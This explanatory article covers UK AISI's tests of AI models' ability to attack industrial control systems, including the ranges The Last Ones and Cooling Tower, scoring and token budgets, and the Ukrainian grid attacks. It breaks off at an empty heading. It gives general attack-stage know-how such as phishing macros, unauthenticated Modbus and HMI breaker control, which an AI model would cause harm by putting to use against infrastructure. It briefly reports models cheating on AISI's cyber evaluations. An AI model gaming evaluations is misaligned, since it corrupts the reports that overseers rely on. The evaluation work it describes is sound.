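# Testing frontier AI models on cyberattacks against industrial control systems

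## Industrial control systems, attack chains and cyber ranges

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the controllers, operator screens and networks that run an industrial process, such as the pumps of a waterworks or the breakers of an electricity grid. Governments and security firms now test whether AI models can attack these systems. They put a model in a contained network that resembles a plant's, give it an objective, and record how far it gets from the office computers towards the equipment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, runs an industrial test network called Cooling Tower. It had studied more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Ghanem's talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), developers give the institute access to new models before release, often only briefly,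 so that it can assess their risks.

### From the sensor to the operator

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. For example, a pump fills a water tank above a small town. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. The program has two set points, starting the pump when the level drops below two metres and stopping it at four. As the level rises, the sensor sends new readings, and the PLC automatically compares them with the set points. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US standards agency's handbook, calls this a control loop. A control loop needs a sensor, a controller and an actuator (here the switch that drives the pump),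 and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

The operator uses the human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that shows the level, the pump's state and any alarms, and accepts commands such as a new set point. A utility with forty tanks needs supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), software that lets operators monitor and send commands to a whole network from one room. A SCADA server collects readings from each site at fixed intervals (Stouffer and colleagues give 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and sends set points back, but the PLC at each tank still does the controlling.

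The operator in the control room monitors the water only by a reading that comes from a sensor by way of a PLC and a server. An attacker who can alter the reading along the way can mislead the operator, and one who can send the same commands as the HMI can run the pump.

### The layers of a plant network

Engineers often describe a plant's network in numbered layers, after the Purdue model, which Stouffer and colleagues list among the accepted ways to divide it up. Plants differ in the details, but the water utility would fit roughly like this:

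| Purdue level | What sits there | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Office and company systems | Email, billing, staff accounts |
| Buffer zone | Servers that pass data between office and plant | A copy of the tank readings for the planning staff |
| 3 | Plant-wide operations | The store of past readings, the engineers' workstation |
| 2 | Supervision | SCADA server and HMI |
| 1 | Control | The PLC at the tank |
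| 0 | Physical process | Level sensor and pump |

Information technology (IT), the ordinary computers, servers and accounts of an organisation, sits above the buffer zone, and OT sits below it. Security engineers call the buffer a demilitarised zone, because connections from either side end there and no traffic passes straight through. Stouffer and colleagues advise firewall rules that let a machine communicate only with the layer next to its own, which would stop an office laptop from addressing a PLC. They also advise separate accounts for the two networks, so that a stolen office password does not work in the plant. Some owners also install a gateway that lets data flow in only one direction.

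The effectiveness of the boundary varies a good deal. OT used to be isolated, with its own hardware and protocols. Owners have since connected it to business systems and opened it to remote maintenance, and Stouffer and colleagues conclude that this leaves it far less isolated from the outside world than earlier systems were. Every legitimate route across the boundary is also a possible route for an attacker, such as the engineers' remote-access service, a data server with accounts on both sides, or a laptop carried between them. A firewall at the edge of a layer does not stop an intruder from moving around inside that layer.

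### Why an industrial attack has two parts

An attack chain is the series of steps from an attacker's first access to the final objective. Analysts at Lockheed Martin published an influential version for office networks in 2011. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) argues that the 2011 version does not apply directly to industrial plants, and splits an attack on a plant into two stages.

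The first stage resembles espionage. Attackers study the target, get in (with a deceptive email or stolen credentials, for example), set up a channel for sending commands, and move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and documents. Much of what they need to know about the plant is in engineering files on the office network. The stage ends when they have broken into the control system.

At that point nothing has happened to the water. In the second stage the attackers develop and test a way to change the process, then deliver it and carry it out. To make the tank overflow, rather than just run a pump for a few minutes until someone notices, an intruder has to know which value in the PLC is the upper set point, how fast the tank fills, whether a separate float switch would cut the power, and what the operator would see in the meantime. Assante and Lee expect attackers to do this work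 away from the target, using stolen data and sometimes equipment bought for the purpose. As a result, a long time can pass between the two stages, and defenders seldom see the preparation.

The knowledge an attacker needs for the second stage depends on the intended effect. Disrupting a control system is much easier than changing a process in a specific, planned way. Assante and Lee sort the possible effects into loss, denial and manipulation of the operator's view, of control or of safety equipment. For example, a blank HMI is a loss of view, while an HMI that shows a level of three metres as the tank overflows is a manipulation of view, which is much harder to achieve.

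Attacks do not always include both stages. Attackers used Havex, a spying program, to collect information from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years, and Assante and Lee knew of no second stage that followed. The attack using Stuxnet, malware that reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz facility, included both stages. Attackers can sometimes skip the first stage because some owners have connected parts of their control systems directly to the internet.

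### The Ukrainian grid attacks of 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours. The fullest public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. It describes these as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause blackouts. Assante and Lee helped write it, so its close fit with their two-stage model is not independent evidence for that model.

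The first stage began more than six months before the blackout. The attackers emailed Word and Excel files to office staff, who enabled the macros in them, and the macros installed a remote-control program. The attackers then collected passwords, moved through the office systems posing as authorised users, and found the remote-access connections that led into the control networks. Those connections apparently did not require two-factor authentication. E-ISAC saw no exploit code in the incident. The intruders used functions that the companies' systems already had.

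The second stage took preparation of its own. The three companies managed their grids with three different systems, and the attackers had to learn each one. They also wrote replacement firmware for the devices that pass commands from the control room to the substations, and E-ISAC had high confidence that they tested their tools beforehand. On the afternoon of the attack they took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened the breakers from the HMIs. At the same time they disabled the communication devices, so that nobody could close the breakers remotely. They wiped computers, and they tied up a call centre with thousands of calls. The companies went over to manual operation. (The counts of substations do not quite agree: 30 at one company in one passage of the analysis, at least 27 at all three in another.)

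According to E-ISAC, the attackers caused the outage by opening the breakers with the companies' own software. Some early accounts had blamed the malware, which gave the attackers access and slowed the recovery but did not open the breakers.

A year later, on 17 December 2016 at 23:53 local time, a single substation of Ukrenergo, the country's transmission grid operator, lost power. According to Slowik (2018), the utility began to restore supply after 30 minutes, again by manual operation. Little has been published about the first stage of the attack, and Slowik listed how the attackers entered the control network among the critical questions that earlier accounts had left unanswered.

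In June 2017 two security firms, ESET and Dragos, published analyses of the malware that was probably used in the second stage. It could send commands to breakers in the grid's own protocols, without anyone at an operator's screen. It contained two activation dates, 17 and 20 December 2016, and a component that wiped computers an hour or two later. Dragos reported as confirmed that attackers had used it against Ukrenergo, while ESET called this probable. In E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017), Assante and a colleague rated the claim only "possibly true", three on a scale of five, because the utility had not confirmed finding the malware on its systems. Lee, who by then worked at Dragos, recused himself from the rating.

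If the malware did cause the outage, the attackers had automated what they did by hand a year earlier. Either way, both cases suggest caution about how much process knowledge an attacker needs. Opening breakers from an operator's screen requires studying the screen but little engineering. The effect is also limited. E-ISAC rated the 2015 outages as low in their impact on the whole power system because they reached a small share of Ukraine's consumers and ended within hours. Stuxnet, which aimed at destruction, relied on data that investigators believe the attackers had gathered over many years.

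### What changes on the OT side

An attacker who crosses the boundary enters an unfamiliar kind of network, where controllers and SCADA servers exchange messages in specialised protocols, some of them proprietary. Engineers designed many of these protocols for isolated networks. The basic form of Modbus, one of the most common, can't check who sent a command, so a device using it carries out any correctly formed command it receives. Success therefore depends less on breaking through logins than it does in an office network, and more on knowing what to send.

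Stouffer and colleagues put the lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for IT. Many systems may lack encryption, password protection or error logs. Owners have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead to install an update, and some systems run on operating systems that vendors no longer support, so known flaws stay open for years. All this helps an intruder, but a PLC has little memory to spare, and many tools that work on an office computer will not run on it.

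To change a PLC's program, and not just the values it works with, an engineer uses the manufacturer's software on an engineering workstation. An attacker has to learn or imitate that software. Some controllers also have a physical key switch, which Stouffer and colleagues advise owners to leave in the "Run" position except during programming.

Even with the right software open, an attacker may not know which output drives the pump. The PLC's memory may hold little more than numbered values, whose meanings are found in the engineering drawings or known to an experienced engineer at the plant. Assante and Lee regard this as the main difference between an industrial attack and an ordinary one, because an attacker who wants to produce a chosen effect must first learn the engineering that shapes that plant's controls.

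Plants whose processes can injure people often have a safety system alongside the control system, with its own sensors, logic and valves. It brings the plant to a safe state when a reading passes a fixed limit. Traditionally the two systems share no network, so an attacker who has compromised every HMI still has not reached the safety system. Some newer designs connect them, and Assante and Lee warn that a shared network saves the attacker considerable effort.

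Mistakes also have worse consequences in a plant than in an office network. A scan that finds nothing useful usually leaves an office network unchanged, but in a plant the scan itself can interrupt communications or make a network card fail, as Assante and Lee note. An intruder may therefore cause a shutdown by accident. The scan may also give the intruder away, because traffic between controllers is regular and predictable. Stouffer and colleagues point out that defenders can use this regularity to spot anomalies if they know what normal traffic looks like.

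### Tasks, ranges and testbeds

Tests vary in how much of this they reproduce. The simplest are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained security problems in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string, usually from a vulnerable server. A program checks the string, so grading is easy, and public competitions provide human results for comparison. Ghanem acknowledged that most CTFs use only Linux servers, include at most a handful of machines that are all visible to one another, have hardly any false trails, and only require finding a piece of information. An industrial CTF might ask for a value hidden in a recording of PLC traffic. Finding it is useful evidence that the model can read the protocol, but the task doesn't test whether the model can reach the PLC or decide what to do there.

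A cyber range is a contained network of machines on which attacks can be run safely and scored. AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines running several operating systems, with firewalls between network segments. The model has to explore, back out of dead ends, and use what it finds in one part of the network to make progress in another. For OT, Ghanem described emulating controller hardware and checking whether the model can affect it, which tests the capability of interest more directly than checking whether the model found a string.

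Many ranges lack defenders, and they also leave out parts of an attack. When Ghanem spoke in early 2025, AISI's ranges gave the model initial access at the start, so they did not test whether it could break in by email, as the attackers did in Ukraine. A model in a range also usually develops its attack directly on the target, which Assante and Lee expect only of brazen attackers with a low opinion of the defence. Such a test does not include the long private rehearsal that they describe.

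A testbed is a contained test environment that includes real industrial equipment, such as a commercial PLC connected to a working pump. Real equipment can fail in ways that the programmer of an emulated PLC didn't include. For example, a scan can make a real PLC's network card fail, but if the emulated version leaves out that fault, the range will record a clean success where a real plant might have stopped. Testbeds take longer to reset, since somebody may have to drain a tank and reload the controller before the next attempt, whereas a range made of virtual machines can restart from a stored copy.

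### How testers score a run

Range designers usually divide the attack chain into steps and report one or more of three scores. The first is full completion, the share of attempts in which the model reached the final objective. The second is the average number of steps completed, which measures partial progress. The third is whether the model succeeded within a token budget, a limit on how much text it can read and write in one run (a token is a word or part of one).

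Completion rate and average steps completed can rank models in opposite orders. For example, two models might each make ten attempts at a range with ten steps. The first completes the whole chain once and stops after step four in the other nine attempts, so its completion rate is 10% and its average is 4.6 steps. The second stops after step six every time, so its completion rate is 0% and its average is 6 steps. The first model is more worrying if the concern is a single successful attack, and the second if a human expert is expected to take over halfway. The average also counts all steps equally, though one may take an expert ten minutes and another may take two days.

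Full completion is a rough measure when a model makes only a few attempts. In its trends report, AISI repeated each task ten times per model unless it stated otherwise. A model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all ten about 6% of the time (0.75^10), so a score of zero out of ten does not prove that a model cannot do the task.

Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. AISI found that the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold. Results depend on the token budget too, because a model that reaches the limit might have got further with a larger one. Two completion rates are therefore comparable only if the budgets were about equal. One budget usually has to cover the whole attack chain, so a model that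 uses most of it in the office network has little left for the plant.

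## The Last Ones: the UK institute's corporate network range

An attacker who comes in through a company's office network has to take over much of it before reaching any pump or breaker. AISI built a range called The Last Ones to simulate only this corporate network stage, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute's earlier tests had measured single skills, but a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines.

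### From chat questions to capture-the-flag tasks

AISI began to track models' cyber skills in 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute's first method was chat-based probing, in which a specialist questions a model and judges the answers. In a version that Ghanem described and AISI still used in 2025, the tester plays an attacker of modest skill, states a goal, asks the model for the steps, and asks for more detail wherever the answers look worrying. This is quick, but it gives the tester an impression rather than a measurement, and a model that describes an attack well may be unable to carry one out.

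Many evaluators in 2023 used fixed questions with graded answers. Ghanem said that AISI went straight to CTFs instead. It commissioned its own tasks before adapting public ones because it believed it knew better than competition organisers which risks it wanted to measure. Players also post solutions to public tasks online, so a model may have been trained on them. But AISI had no competition results to compare with for its own tasks and had to find people to attempt them.

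A CTF score is also all or nothing, so a model that fails at the last obstacle scores the same as one that never got started. AISI tried to recover some of the lost information by dividing tasks into stages and using automated graders to read the logs and note where runs got stuck. Testers also gave models hints between actions to see how close they were to a solution.

By spring 2026 these tasks were nearly too easy to test the best models. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview also solved all six of the tasks that AISI expects to take a human expert eight hours or more. It solved them on every attempt, with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens per task.

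### What makes a good range hard to build

Ghanem's main complaint about CTFs was that they leave out dull work. An intruder in a company network spends much of the time on reconnaissance, finding out which machines exist and what they are for, but competition organisers cut this because it bores players. Ghanem thought this work was probably among the most valuable things to measure, since models and people may differ most in how much of it they can get through. CTFs also seldom include good defensive monitoring, and he said he would probably first want to check how well a model avoids getting caught.

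After looking at existing ranges, AISI chose to build its own from scratch, although adding a monitor, a false trail or a second operating system to an existing task could have fixed any single fault. Some of the existing ranges dated from the early 2020s and were designed for the AI systems of that time or for scripted tools. Others were designed to train people. A training range often demonstrates one vulnerability, with few possible actions and little to confuse the trainee. Real corporate networks are open-ended, and an attacker may chain several flaws together and still reach a dead end.

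Software can generate ranges with little effort by combining vulnerabilities from a stock list. Ghanem objected that the parts of such a network are unrelated. In a real company, a document on one machine may describe the layout of another network segment, and an attacker who reads it carefully saves hours. Someone has to plan such connections with the whole network in mind.

AISI's standard evaluation software was also poorly suited to simulating a corporate network. It ran tasks in containers, lightweight packages that share an operating system and, in the usual set-up, can all contact one another. Engineers could have added something like firewalls between them, but would still have struggled to run other operating systems or realistic monitoring. AISI therefore used physical servers that host virtual machines, which also let it install unpatched commercial software safely. Most people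 who know how to build such a network are busy defending real ones. Ghanem thought that was probably a good thing, though it helps explain why good ranges are so rare.

### The network and its 32 steps

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The attack consists of 32 steps in sequence, which AISI's chart of the results groups under nine milestones. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the milestones as running from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps.

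Each attempt starts with the model already inside the network. When an audience member asked Ghanem about tricking users into giving up their passwords, he said there are many ways to gain initial access and that the institute was more interested in what a model can do with that access. AISI's ranges also did not test at the time whether a model could manipulate employees once it was inside. In Assante and Lee's two-stage scheme, The Last Ones covers the middle of the first stage, after the break-in and before the attack involves any industrial systems.

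The range is easier to attack than a real company's network because it has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. So the range does not measure the skill that Ghanem would have checked first. The designers also planted a route to the end. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls The Last Ones a simulation of an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network" and contrasts it with Zero Energy, a hardened range without a planted route.

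### The results of April and May 2026

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, came second, averaging 16 steps without completing any attempt.

Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from the three runs it completed. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps. The other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average.

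AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can by itself take over the network of at least a small, vulnerable and weakly defended company, once someone has gained access to the network and directed the model to attack it. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

A month later AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version of the model saved later in training. It completed 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10.

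With ten attempts each, two models that both had a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The results on The Last Ones alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better than the older one or GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, which the older one had failed to finish, and this supports the claim that it was better than the older one. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require the release of a new model. A score thus applies only to the checkpoint tested, and a later version sold under the same name may do better.

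### Why the token budget matters so much

AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the 2.5 million it allows on the short tasks when comparing models over time. In a network of 20 machines, the model has a lot to read from its tools' output alone.

The evidence for large token budgets comes partly from the institute's work with Irregular, a company that runs its own cyber evaluations. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each organisation gave models from November 2025 and earlier much larger budgets than usual on a selection of its private tasks. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens and added a tool that condensed the record of earlier work, so that the models could keep track of long attempts. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models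 gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, adding about 5.4 points each time. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens, while doubling again from 50 million would take another 50 million for the same gain.

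AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) adds an explanation for why a small token budget limits models most on long attack chains. Across the institute's short cyber tasks and another group's software tasks, the number of tokens a model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that would take a person an hour took a model millions of tokens. By the same rule, a 20-hour task would need between about 8 and 20 times as many (20^0.7 is about 8), or tens of millions. The Last Ones fits this estimate well, because no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, Mythos Preview would never have completed the range, and readers might have concluded that it couldn't.

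Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more, so its score is a lower bound on what it can do. The institute's researchers think extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work. It usually can in a network attack, for example by testing whether a password opens an account.

A larger token budget does not always help. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, levelled off early on The Last Ones and would probably have gained little from more tokens. Even a strong model can make a fatal mistake or follow a useless path, after which any further tokens are wasted. AISI and Irregular therefore suggest looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will not succeed. They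 also caution that they could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and that their samples were too small to determine the true success rates.

### Open-weight models in July 2026

All the models discussed so far are closed, so users can reach them only through the developer, who can watch for misuse and ban accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Defenders therefore have until open-weight models catch up to prepare for attackers who can get the same abilities without those controls.

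AISI measured this delay in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model just under seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest models for cyber work even when it was new. On the short tasks, the delay was four to five months. AISI put the overall delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges.

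GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11. It may have lacked the technical skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. AISI notes that the record of steps alone is not enough to tell which. A human operator could help with the second problem by reminding the model of its plan, but could not as easily help with the first.

At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts are useful only if each has some chance of success, so they wouldn't help with a model that gets stuck at the same early obstacle every time.

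Later in July a stronger model, Kimi K3, narrowed the gap on this range. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released it on 16 July and was about to publish it as open-weight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the UK institute and the US government's testing centre, reports that Kimi K3 completed 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2. Its average was about the same as that of Opus 4.6 in April, though Opus 4.6, released five months before Kimi K3, had completed no run. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

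By then, the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards switched off for the test. Four closed models had completed the range, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 out of ten attempts. Completing the range was much less unusual than it had been in April.

### Using the range to judge an industrial result

The Last Ones is the IT reference point for AISI's industrial range because the two tests have similar conditions. In both, the model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders and, in the April tests, had up to 100 million tokens. If a model can't complete The Last Ones, its failure to reach the controllers in an industrial range could be explained by limited skill at attacking ordinary IT networks. The industrial part of the range is a more plausible cause when the model has completed The Last Ones.

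Success on The Last Ones is only a rough guide to success on other networks, though. The April checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range three times but still got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower, so the office parts of the two ranges evidently require different things.

The step counts are even less comparable. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) lists Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack and The Last Ones as a 32-step attack. A range's designer decides where one step ends and the next begins, and AISI could have scored The Last Ones by its nine milestones instead without changing the network. Completing four of the seven steps in Cooling Tower could therefore represent more or less work than completing 16 of the 32 in The Last Ones. Comparing them would require knowing what each step involved and how long it would take a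 person.

Completion rates avoid this problem because completing a range means reaching the end of the attack chain, however many steps it has. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that gap is only weak evidence that Cooling Tower, the industrial range, is harder.

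## Cooling Tower: the UK institute's industrial control range

Cooling Tower is a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security reports that it has seven steps. A model has to get through IT systems before it can attempt anything on the industrial (OT) side of the network. A completed run therefore gets closer to a plant's equipment than a completed run of The Last Ones, which ends when the model takes over a corporate network.

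Cooling Tower has the same general design as The Last Ones. AISI has experts build each network as a sequence of linked steps, and the model starts inside the network and faces no defenders.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's report on the model's tests and risks) adds a few details about private ranges that outside testers used on the model. The ranges' designers planted weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. Each range has a fixed end state that the attacker must reach, such as stolen data or disrupted equipment.

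### April 2026: stuck in the IT sections

In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower with a budget of 100 million tokens. This was the early checkpoint that had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI added that the failure "does not necessarily show" that the model is bad at attacking OT, because it got stuck on the IT sections of the range.

The steps come in a fixed order, so if a model stops in the IT sections, the test does not measure how well it could have attacked the industrial controllers. For example, if an intruder at the water utility cannot get from the staff email server to the engineers' workstation, nobody learns whether that intruder could have found the upper set point in the PLC and changed it.

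It is also unclear why the model stopped where it did. AISI wrote that it got stuck, which suggests an obstacle it could not pass. Anthropic wrote that it failed to complete the range "within the token limit", which leaves open that it was still making progress when the tokens ran out. A larger token budget would help if the model was still making progress, but probably not if it was stuck. AISI expected scores on its ranges to keep rising with budgets above 100 million tokens, but it was speaking generally, not explaining why these runs stopped.

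### How the failure came to look like an OT failure

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's corporate network, then failed on the industrial range. Readers who see these results side by side could easily misread them as evidence that the model had mastered IT and reached its limit with industrial equipment.

The system card encourages this reading. Anthropic describes the model's success on a corporate network, then its failure on a range "simulating an operational technology environment". It concludes that this failure limits how large an improvement the model represents, and does not mention the range's IT sections. The card names neither AISI nor Cooling Tower, but its results match AISI's so closely that the tests are almost certainly the same. Someone who read only the card would have had no reason to suspect that the model had stopped before the industrial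 steps. The Decoder was more careful in April, when it reported that the model had failed on technology of the kind used in power plants and factories but included AISI's caveat.

If the April results point to any weakness, it is in attacking ordinary computers. The early checkpoint failed seven of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, a network with no defenders, and then got stuck in the IT sections of a second undefended network. The results contain no evidence about PLCs, operator screens or industrial protocols because, according to AISI, the model got stuck before reaching that part of the attack.

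### May 2026: the first completed runs

A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* also noted. GPT-5.5 had matched the early checkpoint's three completions on The Last Ones but had not completed Cooling Tower.

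Completing the range requires a model to carry out every step, so the newer checkpoint's three completed runs included both the IT and the OT parts. These runs are the first evidence from Cooling Tower about OT ability, and they show that the newer checkpoint can carry out the range's industrial steps. Whether the early checkpoint could have done so remains unknown.

However, the figure of 3 in 10 doesn't measure the model's skill at OT, because AISI reported how many runs reached the end but not where the other seven stopped. If all seven stopped in the IT sections, the model succeeded every time it reached the industrial steps, but if all seven reached those steps, it succeeded there only 30% of the time. For someone planning a plant's defences, the first case would suggest that protection depends almost entirely on the boundary between office and plant, and the second that the industrial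 side also provides some.

A second caveat is that AISI announced in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. These three runs may not have involved cheating, but a completion is stronger evidence once someone has checked the log to see that the model carried out the intended kind of attack.

### Two checkpoints under one name

The newer, stronger checkpoint was already in use when AISI published the April result. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, identifies it as the one Anthropic gave to members of Project Glasswing on 7 April. Through Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected companies use the model to find flaws in their own software. The Decoder put the number of companies with access at roughly 50.

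AISI received that checkpoint only after publishing its April post, which discussed the 7 April announcement and so must have come after it. If Epoch AI is right about the versions, the Glasswing companies were already using the stronger checkpoint when AISI told the public that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. That statement was true only of the weaker checkpoint AISI had tested.

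Both organisations disclosed the difference. Anthropic's card says that the outside testers had an "early snapshot", and AISI said in May that its new results came from a newer checkpoint. But both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, and most readers would have taken a result for one as a result for the other. According to Epoch AI, the same confusion affected a wider argument that spring. Some critics said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks, which was roughly true of the early checkpoint.

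Epoch AI also tried to measure the gap between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The stronger checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, and the early checkpoint was very close to it. These estimates put the gap between the checkpoints at four or five months of ordinary progress, but the interval is wide enough that the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

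The index includes Cooling Tower scores for some older models, but not the newer checkpoint's three completions in ten attempts, because AISI had not given that checkpoint's average number of steps. The gap the index shows between the two checkpoints therefore doesn't depend on those completions, which could be partly due to luck.

### How long a negative result lasts

A completed run shows that a particular checkpoint can carry out the attack on that network, and later failures don't change that. A failed run applies only to one checkpoint with one token budget and one scaffold, and changing any of these may reverse the result. With Cooling Tower, the change of checkpoint most likely caused the reversal, since AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges in both months.

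AISI's work on shorter tasks gives a rough idea of how quickly such results go out of date. The institute rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and estimates the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, a task four times too long for today's best model would come within reach in less than ten months. AISI doesn't apply this calculation to its ranges, of which it had only two in May. An attack that works three times in ten is well short of 80% reliability, so a model can first complete a range much earlier than the trend suggests, and one success may be all an attacker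 needs.

A small token budget can make a negative result misleading. In July AISI compared budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens on its short cyber tasks. For the most capable models, the larger budget raised the estimated length of tasks they could complete from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across models from the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI is now trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result by checking whether a model stops making progress as the budget grows. A failure above that budget would be stronger evidence that the model can't do the task, though only for the checkpoint tested.

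Evaluators could help readers by publishing the conditions of each failure. In March AISI asked them to report limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and noted that reporting was inconsistent. The Cooling Tower results show that evaluators should also report which checkpoint they tested and the date they received it.

Repeating a failed test costs little compared with building the range. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost $85, and The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that rate, ten new attempts would cost about $4,250. Getting access is harder, because AISI can test a newer checkpoint of a closed model only when the developer provides it.

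### Later models

The latest Cooling Tower result found is from May 2026. In July, AISI compared open-weight with closed models. It gave step counts for The Last Ones but described the results on its other ranges only as "broadly consistent" with them. If those ranges included Cooling Tower, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro probably did not complete it, because GLM-5.2, the better of the two, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, and no model of that generation had finished Cooling Tower by May.

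The strongest closed models released since then can probably complete Cooling Tower at least sometimes, but this is a guess for any particular model. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. The range may also change, since AISI said in May that it was working on enhancements to its existing ranges and on adding active defences. A later score is comparable with the 3 in 10 of May 2026 only if the model attacked the same network under the same conditions.

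## The Dragos competition of 2025: an AI agent among human teams

In October 2025, an AI agent called CAI finished sixth among more than 1,200 teams in a public industrial security contest. This was almost six months before AISI reported the first completed run on one of its ranges. CAI's developers took the result as evidence that AI can already match or beat human experts at some OT security work. But the contest was a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, so CAI did not have to get through an office network to reach a controller.

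### The contest and its scoring

Dragos, one of the two firms that analysed the Ukrainian grid malware in 2017, runs the contest every year. According to its account of the results, *Another Record-Breaking Year*, nearly 2,000 players from 90 countries registered in 2025. That is fewer than two per team, so many of the teams that CAI outranked probably had only one member.

The contest ran online for 48 hours, from 29 to 31 October, and players used their own tools. The problems followed a fictional group of attackers who send a phishing email to a company called ACME, move through its office network and cross into its control systems. Dragos planned the story around both stages of the industrial attack model that Assante and Lee described.

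Problems were worth between 100 and 1,000 points. Wrong answers carried no penalty. Hints carried no penalty at the three easier difficulty levels and a one-point penalty each at the two harder ones.

Dragos counts 33 problems and reports that three teams solved all of them. CAI's developers count 34, including a 600-point puzzle that they say no team solved. Dragos may have left that puzzle out of its count. The three leading teams each had 19,900 points before deductions for hints, 600 short of the total available in the developers' count.

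### The agent and its human helpers

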